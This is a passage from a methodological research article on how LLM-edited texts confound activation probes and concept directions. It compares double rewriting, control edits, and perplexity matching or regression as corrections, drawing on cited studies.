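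Length mattered more. In three of the datasets, the model's texts were longer than the human ones, and the model used this difference to identify its own. After Ackerman and Panickssery made all texts the same length, the model could still distinguish its text from human writing, but mostly lost the ability to distinguish it from text by other chat models. It had therefore largely been recognizing a style that chat models share, rather than its own writing. The base version of the model failed the task even against human text, which suggests that the ability comes from training as an assistant.

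These findings may be compatible. Wataoka and colleagues asked models which answer was better, while Ackerman and Panickssery asked who wrote the text, and a model may use perplexity for one decision but not the other. Familiarity can affect a model's output without following perplexity, so matching the perplexity of edits by related and unrelated models might still leave a difference in familiarity that a probe could detect.

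### A direction for authorship

Ackerman and Panickssery also found a direction in the activations that affects whether the model claims a text as its own. They computed it as the mean difference over 290 pairs of human and model texts that the model had attributed correctly, then removed the part connected with answer words such as "Yes", "No" and "I".

Adding this vector in the middle layers made the model claim to have written texts regardless of who wrote them, and subtracting it made the model deny having written them. Applying the vector only to the text being judged, and not to the position where the model answers, also worked.

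If a model edits human-written reviews and then reads both versions, the mean difference in activations might include some of this authorship direction. But the vector comes from prompts with questions about authorship, and the experiments don't show that the direction is active when the model just reads a review. Researchers could check for overlap by measuring the cosine similarity between the authorship vector and a "sentiment" direction computed from the model's own edits.

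### Most models are bad at recognising their own text

Other evidence suggests that models barely recognise their own writing. Bai, Shrivastava and colleagues (2025), in *Know Thyself?*, had ten models each write 100 texts of about 100 words and 100 of about 500 words, then asked every model whether it had written each text. Always answering "no" would have been right 90% of the time, but the models averaged 82.1% on the shorter texts and 72.3% on the longer ones.

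When the models had to pick the writer from a list of all ten, they were right 10 to 11% of the time, about the same as guessing. They attributed 94% of the shorter texts and 97.7% of the longer ones to GPT or Claude models, although those models had written only 40% of the texts. Their explanations often linked good writing with these two families.

This is strong evidence against reliable self-recognition in what models say, but not against familiarity in their activations. Ackerman and Panickssery also showed Llama-3-8B-Instruct one text at a time. On BBC summaries, the probability it gave to having written the text was higher for its own summary than for the human one only 61% of the time. Ardoin and colleagues could separate the two kinds of summary almost perfectly using the activations of the similar Llama-3.1-8B, also on BBC summaries. A probe can use information that the model doesn't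 or can't use when it answers a question.

Poor self-recognition complicates another result, from Pombal and colleagues, who asked judges which answers they had written. On LiveCodeBench, the self-preference ratio was 1.88 for answers judges correctly claimed as their own and 0.72 for answers they didn't. Recognition might cause the bias, but judges might also be more likely to both claim and pass a program that looks good to them.

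### Models from different developers share preferences

Choosing an editor from another developer may not fully remove the studied model's familiarity with the edited text, because models from different developers learn from similar text, and some learn from each other's output. Pombal and colleagues note that this probably makes most models related to some degree.

Tang and Qu (2026), in *LLM Validation Makes Minimal-Pair Benchmarks Easier for Language Models*, found a shared preference of this kind. They used sentence pairs from BLiMP and a Quebec French equivalent, in which one sentence is meant to be more acceptable than the other. Native speakers had judged every pair, and Tang and Qu concentrated on those where most speakers agreed with the intended answer. They had Gemini 3.8 Flash rate each sentence from 1 to 5, and flagged a pair if the sentence meant to be more acceptable didn't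 get the higher rating.

Tang and Qu also tested whether ten open models from seven developers gave the intended sentence in each pair a higher probability. The models' accuracy was 18.9 percentage points lower on the flagged pairs than on the others (95% confidence interval 15.8 to 22.1). The gap was similar when Tang and Qu used Claude Sonnet 4.6 or GPT-6 Luna to flag pairs. Across seven filters based on the three LLMs, the flagged pairs were harder in all 70 combinations of filter and open model. Only one of the ten models, Google's Gemma-2-9B, shares a developer with any of the three LLMs, so family resemblance can't explain the pattern.

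The sentences in one French pair differed only in using "matériaux" or "médiums" for a painter's oils and acrylics. About 92% of native speakers chose "matériaux", the intended answer. All seven filters flagged the pair, and eight of the ten open models gave the sentence with "médiums" a higher probability. An editor with the same preference might replace "matériaux" with "médiums" and make the text more predictable to models from other developers without making it more natural to people in Quebec.

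Some of the gap exists because certain sentences are hard for everyone. Pairs that a single native speaker got "wrong" were harder for the models by 13.7 points, and pairs that a majority of three got wrong were harder by 21.7. Gemini's flags identified difficult pairs better than one person's judgement, but not better than three people's. When Gemini, Claude and GPT chose directly between the two sentences, they flagged fewer pairs, and the gaps were 27 to 31 points. These gaps are better evidence that LLMs share preferences that people don't.

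The pattern mostly held in Dutch, where Gemini's flagged pairs were 13.4 points harder and the gap appeared in 66 of 70 combinations. Tang and Qu suggest the models learned from similar text, but say they didn't test this directly. They also measured sentence probabilities, not activations, and no LLM edited the sentences. Still, the results are a good reason to measure the predictability shift even when the editor comes from another developer.

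### Separating family from everything else

Comparing a related editor with an unrelated one isn't enough to measure the family effect, because one editor may simply make text more predictable to every model. A crossed design solves this by having several editors rewrite the same originals and several studied models read every version. The result for editor $e$ and studied model $m$ is then

$$Y_{em} = \mu + \alpha_e + \beta_m + \gamma_{em}$$

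where $\mu$ is the overall average, $\alpha_e$ is the editor's general effect and $\beta_m$ is how strongly the studied model responds to edits in general. The interaction term $\gamma_{em}$ is what remains, and it is specific to the combination. If family matters, it should differ systematically between related and unrelated combinations.

In this invented example, each number is a predictability shift in nats per word:

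| Editor | Studied model from family A | Studied model from family B |
|---|---:|---:|
| From family A | −0.30 | −0.20 |
| From family B | −0.10 | −0.12 |

A researcher who used only the studied model from family A would find that the related editor lowered surprisal by 0.20 nats more than the unrelated one. With only the studied model from family B, the related editor would lower it by 0.08 nats less, and family would seem to have the opposite effect. The average for related combinations minus the average for unrelated ones gives a consistent answer:

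$$\frac{-0.30 - 0.12}{2} - \frac{-0.20 - 0.10}{2} = -0.06$$

Each editor and each studied model appears once in the same-family pairs and once in the cross-family pairs, so their general effects cancel. Most of the apparent advantage of family A's editor came from the editor itself rather than from sharing a family with the studied model.

The same calculation works for judges. Pombal and colleagues compared 12 judges' HealthBench scores for each of 12 models with a reference, and published the differences after subtracting each judge's average difference. Also subtracting each answering model's average leaves the interaction between judge and model. By this measure, judges overrated their own answers by an average of 1.4 points out of 100, and answers from other models in their family by 0.8.

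But these averages come almost entirely from two judges. Gemma-4B and GPT-5 each overrated themselves by more than 8 points, while the other ten averaged about zero. Gemma-4B also accounts for practically all of the preference for relatives. The reference was a vote of five models that together represented every family, which probably hides some bias. Still, the results suggest that a family effect measured in one model may not apply to another.

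In a crossed design for edited text, researchers have to measure surprisal per word or character, since the models may split text into different tokens. They also can't subtract one model's activations from another's, so they first have to reduce each model's activations to a comparable number. This could be how well a probe separates originals from edits, or the cosine similarity between the mean difference in activations from original to edited text and a sentiment direction from human-written reviews. If that number still shows an interaction between related models after researchers account for surprisal, familiarity affects activations through something besides predictability.

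A small version could use existing texts. Van Nuenen's 300 stories have rewrites by GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, whose developers also publish the open-weight models GPT-OSS and Gemma. Running the originals and both sets of rewrites through the two open-weight models would take 1,800 passes and fill a table like the one above. With only two families, though, an unusual pair of models could produce the whole effect, and GPT-OSS gave erratic perplexities on medical notes in *DeVisE*. Adding Llama and Qwen models as both editors and studied models would make the result much more reliable.

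## Comparing edited text with edited text

When researchers compare rewrites with human originals, the editor's habits affect only one side. If the editor writes both sides, those habits should largely cancel. Researchers can do this by having the editor change a concept and then change it back, or by adding control edits, in which the same editor rewrites the same amount of text but leaves the concept alone.

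### Rewriting twice

The first approach comes from *RATE*, which appeared at the ICML machine-learning conference in 2025. For a negative film review, it works as follows:

1. GPT-4o rewrites the review to make it positive, under instructions to change nothing else.
2. GPT-4o rewrites the result to make it negative again, under the same instructions.
3. A reward model scores both rewrites, and the researcher subtracts the negative one's score from the positive one's.

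For a positive review, GPT-4o works in the opposite order. Either way, the human original drops out of the final comparison.

Let $R(y)$ be the reward for text $y$, and let $\mathrm{Re}(y, w)$ be the rewrite of $y$ with sentiment $w$ (1 for positive, 0 for negative). For a negative original, the single-rewrite and double-rewrite estimates are

$$\delta_{\text{single}} = R(\mathrm{Re}(y,1)) - R(y)$$

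$$\delta_{\text{double}} = R(\mathrm{Re}(y,1)) - R(\mathrm{Re}(\mathrm{Re}(y,1),0))$$

For a positive original $y$, the two differences in reward are $R(y) - R(\mathrm{Re}(y,0))$ and $R(\mathrm{Re}(\mathrm{Re}(y,0),1)) - R(\mathrm{Re}(y,0))$. Averaging each over all reviews gives an estimate of the effect of sentiment on the reward.

The scrambled-spelling experiment shows the difference between the two. Only reviews that started with a vowel had typos. The last two columns give the estimated effect of starting with a vowel, which should be zero.

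| Review | Original | Rewrite | Rewrite of rewrite | Single | Double |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Starts with a vowel, has typos | −7.6 | −5.6 | −5.6 | −2.0 | 0.0 |
| Starts with a consonant, no typos | −5.2 | −5.2 | −5.1 | 0.0 | −0.1 |

The −2.0 comes from GPT-4o's spelling corrections, which cancel in the double-rewrite estimate because both rewrites include them. When Reber and colleagues scrambled more of the words, the single-rewrite average moved further from zero, while the double-rewrite average stayed close to it.

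### What the method assumes

The method relies on two assumptions about off-target changes, meaning everything the editor changes besides the concept. The first is that these changes don't depend on the direction of the rewrite. For example, GPT-4o should correct typos equally often whether it is making a review positive or negative. The second is that their effect on the reward is additive, so that correcting a typo raises the reward equally in positive and negative reviews.

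With $z$ for the features that rewriting never changes, such as the film, and $\xi$ for those it may change, such as spelling, the second assumption is

$$R = R_{\text{c}}(w, z) + R_{\text{o}}(\xi)$$

If the first rewrite has off-target features $\xi_1$ and the second has $\xi_2$, the expected double-rewrite difference for a negative original is

$$R_{\text{c}}(1,z) - R_{\text{c}}(0,z) + \mathbb{E}[R_{\text{o}}(\xi_1)] - \mathbb{E}[R_{\text{o}}(\xi_2)]$$

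The last two terms cancel if $\xi_1$ and $\xi_2$ come from the same distribution, which leaves only the effect of the concept. For this to hold, the editor must treat the two directions equally, and a text it has rewritten twice must have the same off-target features, on average, as one it has rewritten once. Spelling correction largely meets the second condition because little is left to correct after one pass, but an editor that makes the text a bit longer with each rewrite does not meet it.

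Reber and colleagues prove that under these assumptions, given bounded scores and a random sample containing both values of the attribute, the estimate is correct on average and its error shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n}$. They call the conditions "merely sufficient". Imperfect rewrites can therefore give a correct answer, but whether a particular editor meets the conditions has to be tested.

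### Results on reward models

In a second test, Reber and colleagues estimated the effect of a film review's length on a sentiment classifier's score. This effect should be close to zero. They varied the mix of about 9,100 reviews, from length and sentiment being unrelated to every positive review being long and every negative one short. The naive estimate, which compares long and short originals without rewriting, changed a lot as the mix varied. The single-rewrite estimate stayed near zero but became steadily more negative, while the double-rewrite estimate hardly changed.

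A third test used 5,148 answers from HelpSteer, a dataset with human ratings of helpfulness and complexity. The true effect of helpfulness on the reward is unknown, but it shouldn't depend on how often helpful answers are also complex. The naive estimate grew as helpfulness and complexity became more correlated, while the double-rewrite estimate was again the most stable.

The choice of method also matters when there is no artificial correlation. Across several leading reward models, the naive method gave much larger effects than double rewriting for length, complexity and helpfulness, and smaller effects for sentiment. Reber and colleagues suggest that reward models' well-known preference for long answers may be mainly an artefact of naive comparisons.

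They also publish scores for eight randomly chosen answers from ELI5, a Reddit forum for simple explanations. The average effect of length across these answers is 0.019 with single rewrites and 0.002 with double rewrites, where the rewards are roughly 0.08 to 0.17. Eight answers are far too few for a reliable estimate. In these texts, GPT-4o added capital letters and formatting when it lengthened casual answers and mostly kept them when it shortened the answers again, which may explain the gap.

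### From rewards to activations

*RATE* covers only single-number scores. The extension to activations below is a new derivation from its theorem and has no experiment behind it.

An activation is a list of numbers, so the same argument applies to each number separately. Replacing the reward $R$ with the activation $h_\ell$ gives a double-rewrite direction for $n$ negative originals:

$$d_\ell^{\text{double}} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\Big[h_\ell(\mathrm{Re}(y_i,1)) - h_\ell(\mathrm{Re}(\mathrm{Re}(y_i,1),0))\Big]$$

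A researcher who already has a direction $u$ can instead use the projection $u \cdot h_\ell(y)$ as the score. The projection is a single number, and the theorem applies to it directly if it satisfies the two assumptions.

In the earlier two-direction model, each text has a concept coordinate and a predictability coordinate. Suppose a negative original is at (0, 0), rewriting it to be positive moves it to (1, 2), and rewriting it to be negative again moves it to (0, 2). The table compares the resulting directions with the concept direction, and includes a case in which the second rewrite makes the text slightly more predictable than the first did.

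| Comparison | Positive text | Negative text | Difference | Cosine with concept |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Rewrite and original | (1, 2) | (0, 0) | (1, 2) | 0.45 |
| Rewrite and rewrite back | (1, 2) | (0, 2) | (1, 0) | 1.00 |
| Same, with a further shift | (1, 2) | (0, 2.5) | (1, −0.5) | 0.89 |

In the last row, the error is smaller than with a single rewrite but has the opposite sign, so the "sentiment" direction points slightly away from predictability. Double rewriting leaves a smaller error whenever the second rewrite shifts predictability less than the first did.

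Additivity is a strong assumption for activations, since predictability might also change the strength of the concept signal. But if the two rewrites are equally predictable, this would change only the length of the difference between their activations, not its direction. It would be more serious if the concept had a different direction in edited text than in human text, because double rewriting would then find only the direction for edited text.

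### Repeated smoothing

Further rewriting seems to make text more predictable in at least one sense. In *Unveiling Attractor Cycles in Large Language Models*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) had eight models paraphrase English sentences 15 times in a row. The perplexity of each paraphrase given the previous one fell quickly and then levelled off. The perplexity of a text given its paraphrase started high and then fell to about the same level, so the first paraphrase was hard to reverse but later ones were much easier. This is only indirect evidence about surprisal in a double rewrite, because Wang and colleagues measured how predictable one version is from another, not how predictable a text is when read by itself.

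Their results still suggest that the largest change comes when an LLM first rewrites human text. *A Comprehensive Dataset for Human vs. AI Generated Text Detection* (2025) describes a detector based on the similar idea that LLMs make fewer edits to LLM-written text than to human text. If fewer edits also mean a smaller shift in predictability, double rewriting should usually improve on a single rewrite.

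Researchers can also cancel the effect of repeated smoothing by starting from both negative and positive originals. Suppose a text's predictability coordinate is 2 after one rewrite and 2.5 after two, whichever way the editor changes the sentiment. For negative originals, the difference is (1, −0.5), as before. For positive originals, the negative version comes from one rewrite and the positive version from two, so the difference is (1, 2.5) − (0, 2) = (1, 0.5). With equal numbers of negative and positive originals, the average difference is (1, 0).

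Some of the results from *RATE* are less informative about smoothing. In the length experiment, half the originals were long and half were short, so any smoothing that was the same in both directions would have cancelled out. Reporting the two halves separately would reveal any such smoothing.

### When the two directions differ

Averaging over positive and negative originals doesn't remove the predictability difference if the editor treats the two sentiments differently. If positive rewrites always end at a predictability of 2 and negative ones at 2.5, the positive rewrite minus the negative one is (1, −0.5) whether the original was positive or negative.

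An editor might well behave this way. *Mutation Without Variation* (2026) describes earlier research in which LLMs repeatedly rewrote texts, and the texts' positivity, toxicity and difficulty moved towards stable values. An editor that tends towards mildly positive text would follow that tendency when editing in one direction and work against it when editing in the other, which could affect the wording of its edits as well as their sentiment.

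Texts without a clear sentiment can also cause an imbalance. In one example from *RATE*, the assistant asked whether someone wanted to fold clothes "so that they're always the same size". After two rewrites, the question was whether the clothes were "annoyingly the same size". Such odd wording probably has high surprisal. Reber and colleagues avoid datasets where the attribute is often this poorly defined.

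In another example, GPT-4o changed the description of a seafood soup from "great" to "wonderful" and then to "disappointing", although the dataset labelled the original as negative. The single-rewrite estimate was 0.002 and the double-rewrite estimate was 0.052. The larger estimate measures the contrast between praise and criticism, which is the contrast needed for a sentiment direction, but it exaggerates how much rewriting the original changed the reward.

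Double rewriting should also preserve any difference in predictability that comes from the sentiment itself. It removes only the part of the difference caused by the editor, so it can't produce a sentiment direction unaffected by differences in predictability.

### Control edits

The researcher can use a control edit instead of rewriting the text back to its original sentiment. The editor produces two versions of a negative review. One makes the review positive, and the other, the control, rewrites the same sentences of the original without changing their sentiment. The researcher then subtracts the control's activation from the positive version's. In the ideal case, the positive version is at (1, 2) and the control is at (0, 2), so the difference is again (1, 0).

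In *Coherence-Aware Distributional Evaluation of Open-Ended Text Generation*, Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) used LLM-edited controls to study whether activations respond to incoherent writing. They started with 500 human-written passages of 100 to 400 words and had Qwen3-30B-A3B rewrite one, two or three sentences in each. In some versions, the model introduced a contradiction, reversed a cause and its effect, drifted off topic or broke a transition. In the controls, it paraphrased the same number of sentences while preserving their claims. The remaining sentences stayed the same.

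They then measured how far each set of edited passages was from a large set of human texts, in perplexity or in activations. They expressed the result as a z-score, the number of standard deviations above the typical distance between two sets of human text. The rows below use different measurements, so only scores within a row are comparable. Each score is for three edited sentences.

| Measurement | Contradiction | Causal reversal | Topic drift | Control paraphrase |
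|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| GPT-2-large, log perplexity | 1.1 | 0.8 | 1.8 | 1.4 |
| GPT-2-large, last-token activation | 27.6 | 23.1 | 18.9 | 27.3 |
| Qwen3.5-9B, activation after prompt | 26.9 | 17.4 | 27.5 | 10.9 |
| Qwen3.5-27B, activation after prompt | 84.3 | 25.6 | 79.7 | 6.0 |

In the control, harmless paraphrases moved GPT-2's activations as far as the contradictions did, so the 27.6 in the second row is not strong evidence that the activations respond to contradictions in particular. The large Qwen model, which was given each passage inside a prompt about the passage's coherence, responded much more to the contradictions than to the paraphrases.

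In the first two rows, GPT-2's average log perplexity barely changed, while its last-token activations changed a lot. This also supports the earlier evidence that editing can change activations without changing perplexity much. The comparison is imperfect because the two z-scores come from different statistics.

GPT-2's response to the control was also no larger after three paraphrased sentences (27.3) than after one (27.8). If the response reflected the amount of editing, it would probably be larger after three. All the LLM-edited passages may share some small artefact, perhaps in how they end, which would especially affect a last-token activation. A control edit is useful here because it should contain the same artefact, even if nobody has identified it.

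The study used an LLM editor in only 12 of its 40 damaged conditions. The rest used rule-based edits, such as shuffling words, so in those conditions the control paraphrase was LLM-edited but the damaged text wasn't. With GPT-2-XL's last-token activations, paraphrases produced a reliably larger response than damage in 28 of the 40 conditions. Some of that reversal may come from this mismatch rather than from GPT-2-XL being insensitive to incoherence.

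Liu and colleagues also used a human-splice control in a test where sentences from diffusion language models (which generate text differently from most LLMs) replaced 10, 25 or 50% of a passage. The control replaced sentences in the same pattern with human-written ones from other documents. It also produced a large response, so inserting sentences that don't fit was enough to cause the effect, even when people had written them. For film reviews, a researcher could splice in human-written sentences with the same sentiment to separate the effect of disrupting a review from the effect of an LLM's style.

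Liu and colleagues made the most direct comparison of edited text with edited text in a smaller experiment, which used correct paraphrases of answers to reading-comprehension questions as the reference instead of human text. With the 27B model, a second set of correct paraphrases had a z-score of −0.4, so it was indistinguishable from the reference. Answers with a wrong number, entity or negation scored between 112 and 381. This is encouraging, but the model's prompt included the source text, and a distance between groups doesn't show whether a direction computed from them would be right.

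### Making the control large enough

A control edit has to match the intended edit in size. *Compared to What?* (2026) paraphrased medical vignettes, aiming to change as many tokens as various other edits did. Matching was nearly exact for small edits but often failed for large ones, and every failure left the control too small. In one case, the intended edit took 222 token operations, while the closest paraphrase reached only 142 after 50 retries.

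A control edit that is too small leaves some of the original bias in place. If the positive version is at (1, 2) but the control only reaches (0, 1.2), the difference is (1, 0.8), which has a cosine of 0.78 with (1, 0). This error tilts the direction towards predictability, whereas repeated smoothing in a double rewrite of a negative original tilts it away. Using both designs on the same reviews is therefore a useful check. If the two directions are nearly the same, neither error is likely to be large.

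Matching the number of edited sentences doesn't guarantee that the edits are equally surprising. One broken transition in the coherence study added that "the moon is made of green cheese", which is more surprising than any faithful paraphrase would be. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that a contradiction has to change what a text claims, so a harmless control can't match it in every respect. The same is true of edits that change a review's sentiment.

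Control edits can also test a direction after a researcher has computed it. *CG-Probes* (Řeháček, Dušek and colleagues, 2026) tested directions for the medical risk and sensitivity of patients' search queries this way. Changing a query's sensitivity moved its score only 1.9 times as far as a paraphrase that kept the topic did, so wording that should have been irrelevant had about half the effect of the intended change. The paper used the output vectors of embedding models, each of which represents a whole text, but the same ratio would work for any projection of an activation.

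### Cost and remaining bias

Both designs need two LLM calls per original. The calls for a control edit can run at the same time, but in a double rewrite the first call has to finish before the second starts. Neither design is expensive at the prices Reber and colleagues paid, though repeated attempts to match the size of an edit would make controls cost more.

| | Double rewrite | Control edit |
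|---|---|---|
| Compared texts | Rewrite and rewrite back | Rewrite and control |
| Rewrites behind each text | One and two | One and one |
| Main assumption | The second rewrite adds no off-target change | The control has the same off-target changes as the intended edit |
| Likely error | Too much smoothing on one side | Too small a control |

Another method rewrites each review only once, turning negative reviews positive and positive reviews negative, so that each sentiment group contains as many edited texts as originals. If negative originals at (0, 0) move to (1, 2) and positive originals at (1, 0) move to (0, 2), the positive-minus-negative differences are (1, 2) and (1, −2), which average to (1, 0). However, half of any difference in predictability between the positive and negative originals remains. This is why single rewrites failed in the spelling experiment, where only reviews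 starting with a vowel had typos.

A small remaining gap in predictability affects trained probes more than mean differences. Rewrites by one editor may vary less in predictability than human reviews. If the remaining gap is −0.5 and the spread within each group is 0.5, the earlier formula for a linear classifier gives predictability a weight of −2, compared with 1 for a concept with a gap and spread of 1. The mean difference then has a cosine of 0.89 with the concept, and the probe has a cosine of 0.45.

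### Losing the human text

Both designs remove human-written text from the comparison, but researchers often want to use the resulting probe on human writing. A direction can separate positive from negative rewrites perfectly and still work poorly on reviews with slang, typos and unusual phrasing. Kumar's deception probes failed in a similar way when the style of the answers changed.

*RATE* reports that the rewards for a set of assistant responses didn't return to their original distribution after two sentiment rewrites. The double-rewrite comparison removes this permanent change from the estimate, but the estimate may not apply to the original texts if the change also affects how a model responds to sentiment.

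The urgency directions in *CG-Probes* are a partial counterexample from the other design. Řeháček and colleagues computed them mostly by comparing real queries with LLM rewrites that described more urgent problems, so the directions could have captured the editor's style. On 90 real queries, the best directions still agreed fairly well with oncologists, scoring 0.65 for medical urgency and 0.81 for psychological urgency, where 1 is perfect agreement. However, they chose the best configurations using the same queries, which is the test's main weakness. The data available for evaluation also included only two real examples of the highest psychological risk.

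Comparing edited texts with each other is therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for a useful probe. Researchers can compute a direction from edited texts alone, then test it on the originals and on other human-written reviews that no LLM has edited. If the direction separates positive from negative rewrites but not human reviews, it probably depends on something specific to edited text.

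## Matching and adjusting for perplexity

Researchers can also correct for predictability statistically if they have only single rewrites or if a gap remains after double rewriting. They can first check how well perplexity alone separates the groups. Then they can choose edits that match the originals in perplexity, subtract the effect of surprisal from the activations, or test the finished probe on texts that differ in surprisal but not in sentiment.

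### A perplexity-only baseline

A researcher gets this baseline by running every text through the studied model, in the same format used for recording activations, and classifying the texts by average surprisal alone. If a sentiment probe has an AUROC of 0.95 and surprisal alone gets 0.93, the probe's score is weak evidence that it detects sentiment. If surprisal alone gets only 0.55, the probe must be using something besides average surprisal.

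The perplexity baseline for LLM-edited reviews is hard to guess. In *Detecting the Machine* (2026), perplexity distinguished LLM-written from human-written text with an AUROC of 0.891 to 0.931 on two question-answering datasets. The median perplexity of the LLM text was 0.24 to 0.45 times that of the human text, which means its average surprisal was about 0.8 to 1.4 nats lower. Rewriting had a much smaller effect in van Nuenen's experiment, and the likelihood detector in *SV-Detect* was close to chance on polished text.

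The baseline also depends on how much the texts vary. If average surprisal follows a bell curve with the same standard deviation $\sigma$ in both groups, a shift of $\Delta s$ gives

$$\text{AUROC} = \Phi\left(\frac{|\Delta s|}{\sqrt{2}\,\sigma}\right)$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. A shift of 0.25 nats gives 0.72 if $\sigma$ is 0.3 nats but only 0.57 if $\sigma$ is 1.

A low AUROC doesn't rule out a perplexity confound in the mean-difference direction, because that direction depends only on the average shift. Researchers should therefore also report how often the edited version is more predictable than its original.

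An AUROC below 0.5 needs to be subtracted from 1, because a probe can learn that edited texts are less predictable as easily as it can learn that they are more predictable. In Kumar's study, a baseline that used only the words of each answer scored below 0.5 for the two largest models, which made the deception probe's advantage over it look bigger than it was.

A high baseline makes the probe's score hard to interpret but doesn't prove that the probe uses the confound. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) reports a probe that predicted a label related to a model's training cutoff with 98.2% accuracy. Text features alone reached 94.0 to 95.2%, mostly because the year mentioned in a question revealed the label. The paper therefore treats the probe's score as a check that the experiment worked, not as evidence about the model's internals.

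Shuffling labels gives a second baseline that uses the activations themselves. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) shuffled the labels among activations from the same position in the chain of reasoning and trained control probes on the result, to rule out that its real probes were only detecting position. The control probes could learn only each position's success rate, so the difference in AUROC between the real and control probes came from something other than those rates.

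For edited reviews, a researcher could sort the texts into narrow perplexity bins and shuffle the "edited" and "original" labels within each bin. A bin with 40 edited texts and 10 originals would keep its 40 "edited" labels, but they would be randomly assigned to its 50 texts. *Learning to Read Out* (2026) similarly shuffles labels within bins of token frequency, length and other properties. It does this 20 times per category, so the smallest possible p-value is 1/21, or about 0.048. A few hundred shuffles would allow a much more precise comparison.

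### Matching edits to originals

If perplexity predicts the label too well, the researcher can choose texts for which it doesn't. *Probing the Probing Paradigm* (2020) used a simple version of this idea, selecting examples that all had the same value of a linguistic property so that the property couldn't help a model tell the classes apart. Two texts rarely have exactly the same perplexity, so matching on it requires a tolerance.

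The editor writes several positive versions of each negative review, and the studied model scores them all. The researcher keeps the version closest to the original in average surprisal, provided the difference is within the tolerance. In this invented example, the tolerance is 0.05 nats, or about 5% in perplexity:

| Review | Original (nats) | Edit 1 | Edit 2 | Edit 3 | Edit kept | Shift |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---|---:|
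| A | 3.10 | 2.80 | 2.95 | 3.07 | 3 | −0.03 |
| B | 2.60 | 2.45 | 2.58 | 2.70 | 2 | −0.02 |
| C | 3.60 | 3.15 | 3.25 | 3.30 | none | |
| D | 2.90 | 2.70 | 2.94 | 2.82 | 2 | +0.04 |

With only the first edit of each review, the average shift would be −0.275 nats. In the three matched pairs, it is about −0.003.

Review C, the least predictable original, drops out because every edit made it much more predictable. Without it, the originals' average falls from 3.05 to 2.87. In real data, the lost reviews would probably include many with slang and typos, since these give an editor the most to tidy, and the resulting direction might work poorly on them. *Learning to Read Out* relaxes its matching rule when a bin is empty, which keeps more examples. With perplexity, however, this would bring the shift back for the reviews that the editor changes most.

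Generating more edits per review would reduce these losses. If one edit in ten falls within the tolerance, eight edits give a 57% chance of at least one match, and 20 give an 88% chance. At the price Reber and colleagues paid, 20 edits for each of 25,000 reviews would cost roughly $600. Varying the prompt or editor would probably produce a wider range of perplexities than varying the temperature, which made little difference in *Perplexity-Trap*.

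However, the edits that remain after matching are unusual. If an editor normally makes text more predictable, then in these cases it may have left the typos alone, or it may have corrected them and added an odd phrase that cancels the effect. In the second case, matching selects for a new difference that a probe could learn instead, because the original has surprising spelling and the edit has surprising vocabulary.

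Texts with the same average surprisal can also differ at individual tokens, as in the polished text where an editor inserted an implausible number. A researcher can match surprisal at the token where activations are read as well as the average, but this requires generating many more edits. If one edit in ten meets each requirement and the two are independent, only one in 100 meets both, and 20 edits have an 18% chance of including a match.

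### True and false statements with similar perplexity

*Are the Hidden States Hiding Something?* (Servedio, De Bellis and colleagues, 2025) applies perplexity matching to true and false statements rather than edited texts. An earlier dataset created false statements by random substitution, such as giving hydrogen the atomic number 34. Many were so implausible that a probe might detect their low likelihood instead of their falsehood.

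Servedio and colleagues filled the same templates with every available wrong value and used the model they were studying to compute the perplexity of each resulting statement. They kept a false statement only if its perplexity was less than 1.1 times that of the true one, then sampled from the most plausible candidates. They also discarded a fact if the true version wasn't among the 10% of candidates with the lowest perplexity, because they assumed the model didn't know it.

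The probe was a small neural network tested on a topic that was not in its training data. The table shows its accuracy on activations from layer 16 of Llama 2 7B. The averages exclude a sixth topic that has no matched version.

| Topic | Original statements | Matched statements, probe trained on original data | Matched statements, probe trained on matched data |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Cities | 0.92 | 0.89 | 0.93 |
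| Inventions | 0.88 | 0.79 | 0.80 |
| Chemical elements | 0.70 | 0.68 | 0.66 |
| Animals | 0.79 | 0.58 | 0.63 |
| Companies | 0.87 | 0.78 | 0.83 |
| Average | 0.83 | 0.74 | 0.77 |

Accuracy fell by six to nine points on average but stayed well above chance. With OPT-6.7B, an older model, average accuracy at its best layer fell from 0.72 to about 0.64. The rule set no lower limit on perplexity, and the false statements were often more predictable than the true ones. A probe that rated likelier statements as true would have got many of those pairs wrong, so the above-chance accuracy is fairly good evidence that the network used something besides likelihood.

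The size of the drop doesn't show how much of the original accuracy came from likelihood, because plausible mistakes are also harder to recognise and some topics had few statements after matching. The animal data for Llama contained only 116 statements.

Accuracy was much lower when Servedio and colleagues took true and false answers from the model's own attempts at trivia questions. They chose questions that the model answered correctly about half the time, and the layer-16 probe averaged 0.59. Taking both kinds of answer from the same model and the same question may have removed most of the likelihood cue, but the model may also have had little information about which answers were right.

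### Subtracting the effect of surprisal

Regression avoids throwing texts away. The researcher estimates how activations change with surprisal,

$$h(x) = a + b\,s(x) + e(x)$$

and then uses $h(x) - \hat{b}\,s(x)$ in place of $h(x)$. Here $b$ is a list with one slope for each number in the activation. For a finished probe, it's enough to regress its score on surprisal, which requires a single slope.

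The choice of texts for estimating the slope matters a lot. Suppose the researcher uses the edited and original reviews together. Because the edited ones are both more positive and more predictable, the regression attributes some of the effect of sentiment to surprisal. In the two-direction model, the estimated slope is

$$\hat{b} = v_s + k\,v_c, \qquad k = \frac{\mathrm{Cov}(c,s)}{\mathrm{Var}(s)}$$

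If the groups are the same size, and sentiment and surprisal are unrelated within each group, the difference that remains after the correction is

$$d_{\text{adjusted}} = (\Delta c - k\,\Delta s)\,v_c = (1-\rho^2)\,\Delta c\,v_c$$

where $\rho$ is the correlation between surprisal and the label. The direction is now right, but the difference has shrunk. A correlation of 0.4 leaves 84% of it. In Marks and Tegmark's Spanish translations, where truth and log probability correlate at 0.95, about 10% would remain. Most other variation in the activations would stay the same, so a probe would find the concept much harder to detect.

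A better choice is to estimate the slope on human-written negative reviews not used elsewhere in the study. Sentiment varies little among them, so the slope mostly reflects the effect of surprisal. Using separate texts also prevents the correction from fitting accidental features of the test set. This still assumes that surprisal affects activations equally in human and edited text, which may not be true. CDC showed that a coefficient from one dataset can overcorrect badly on another.

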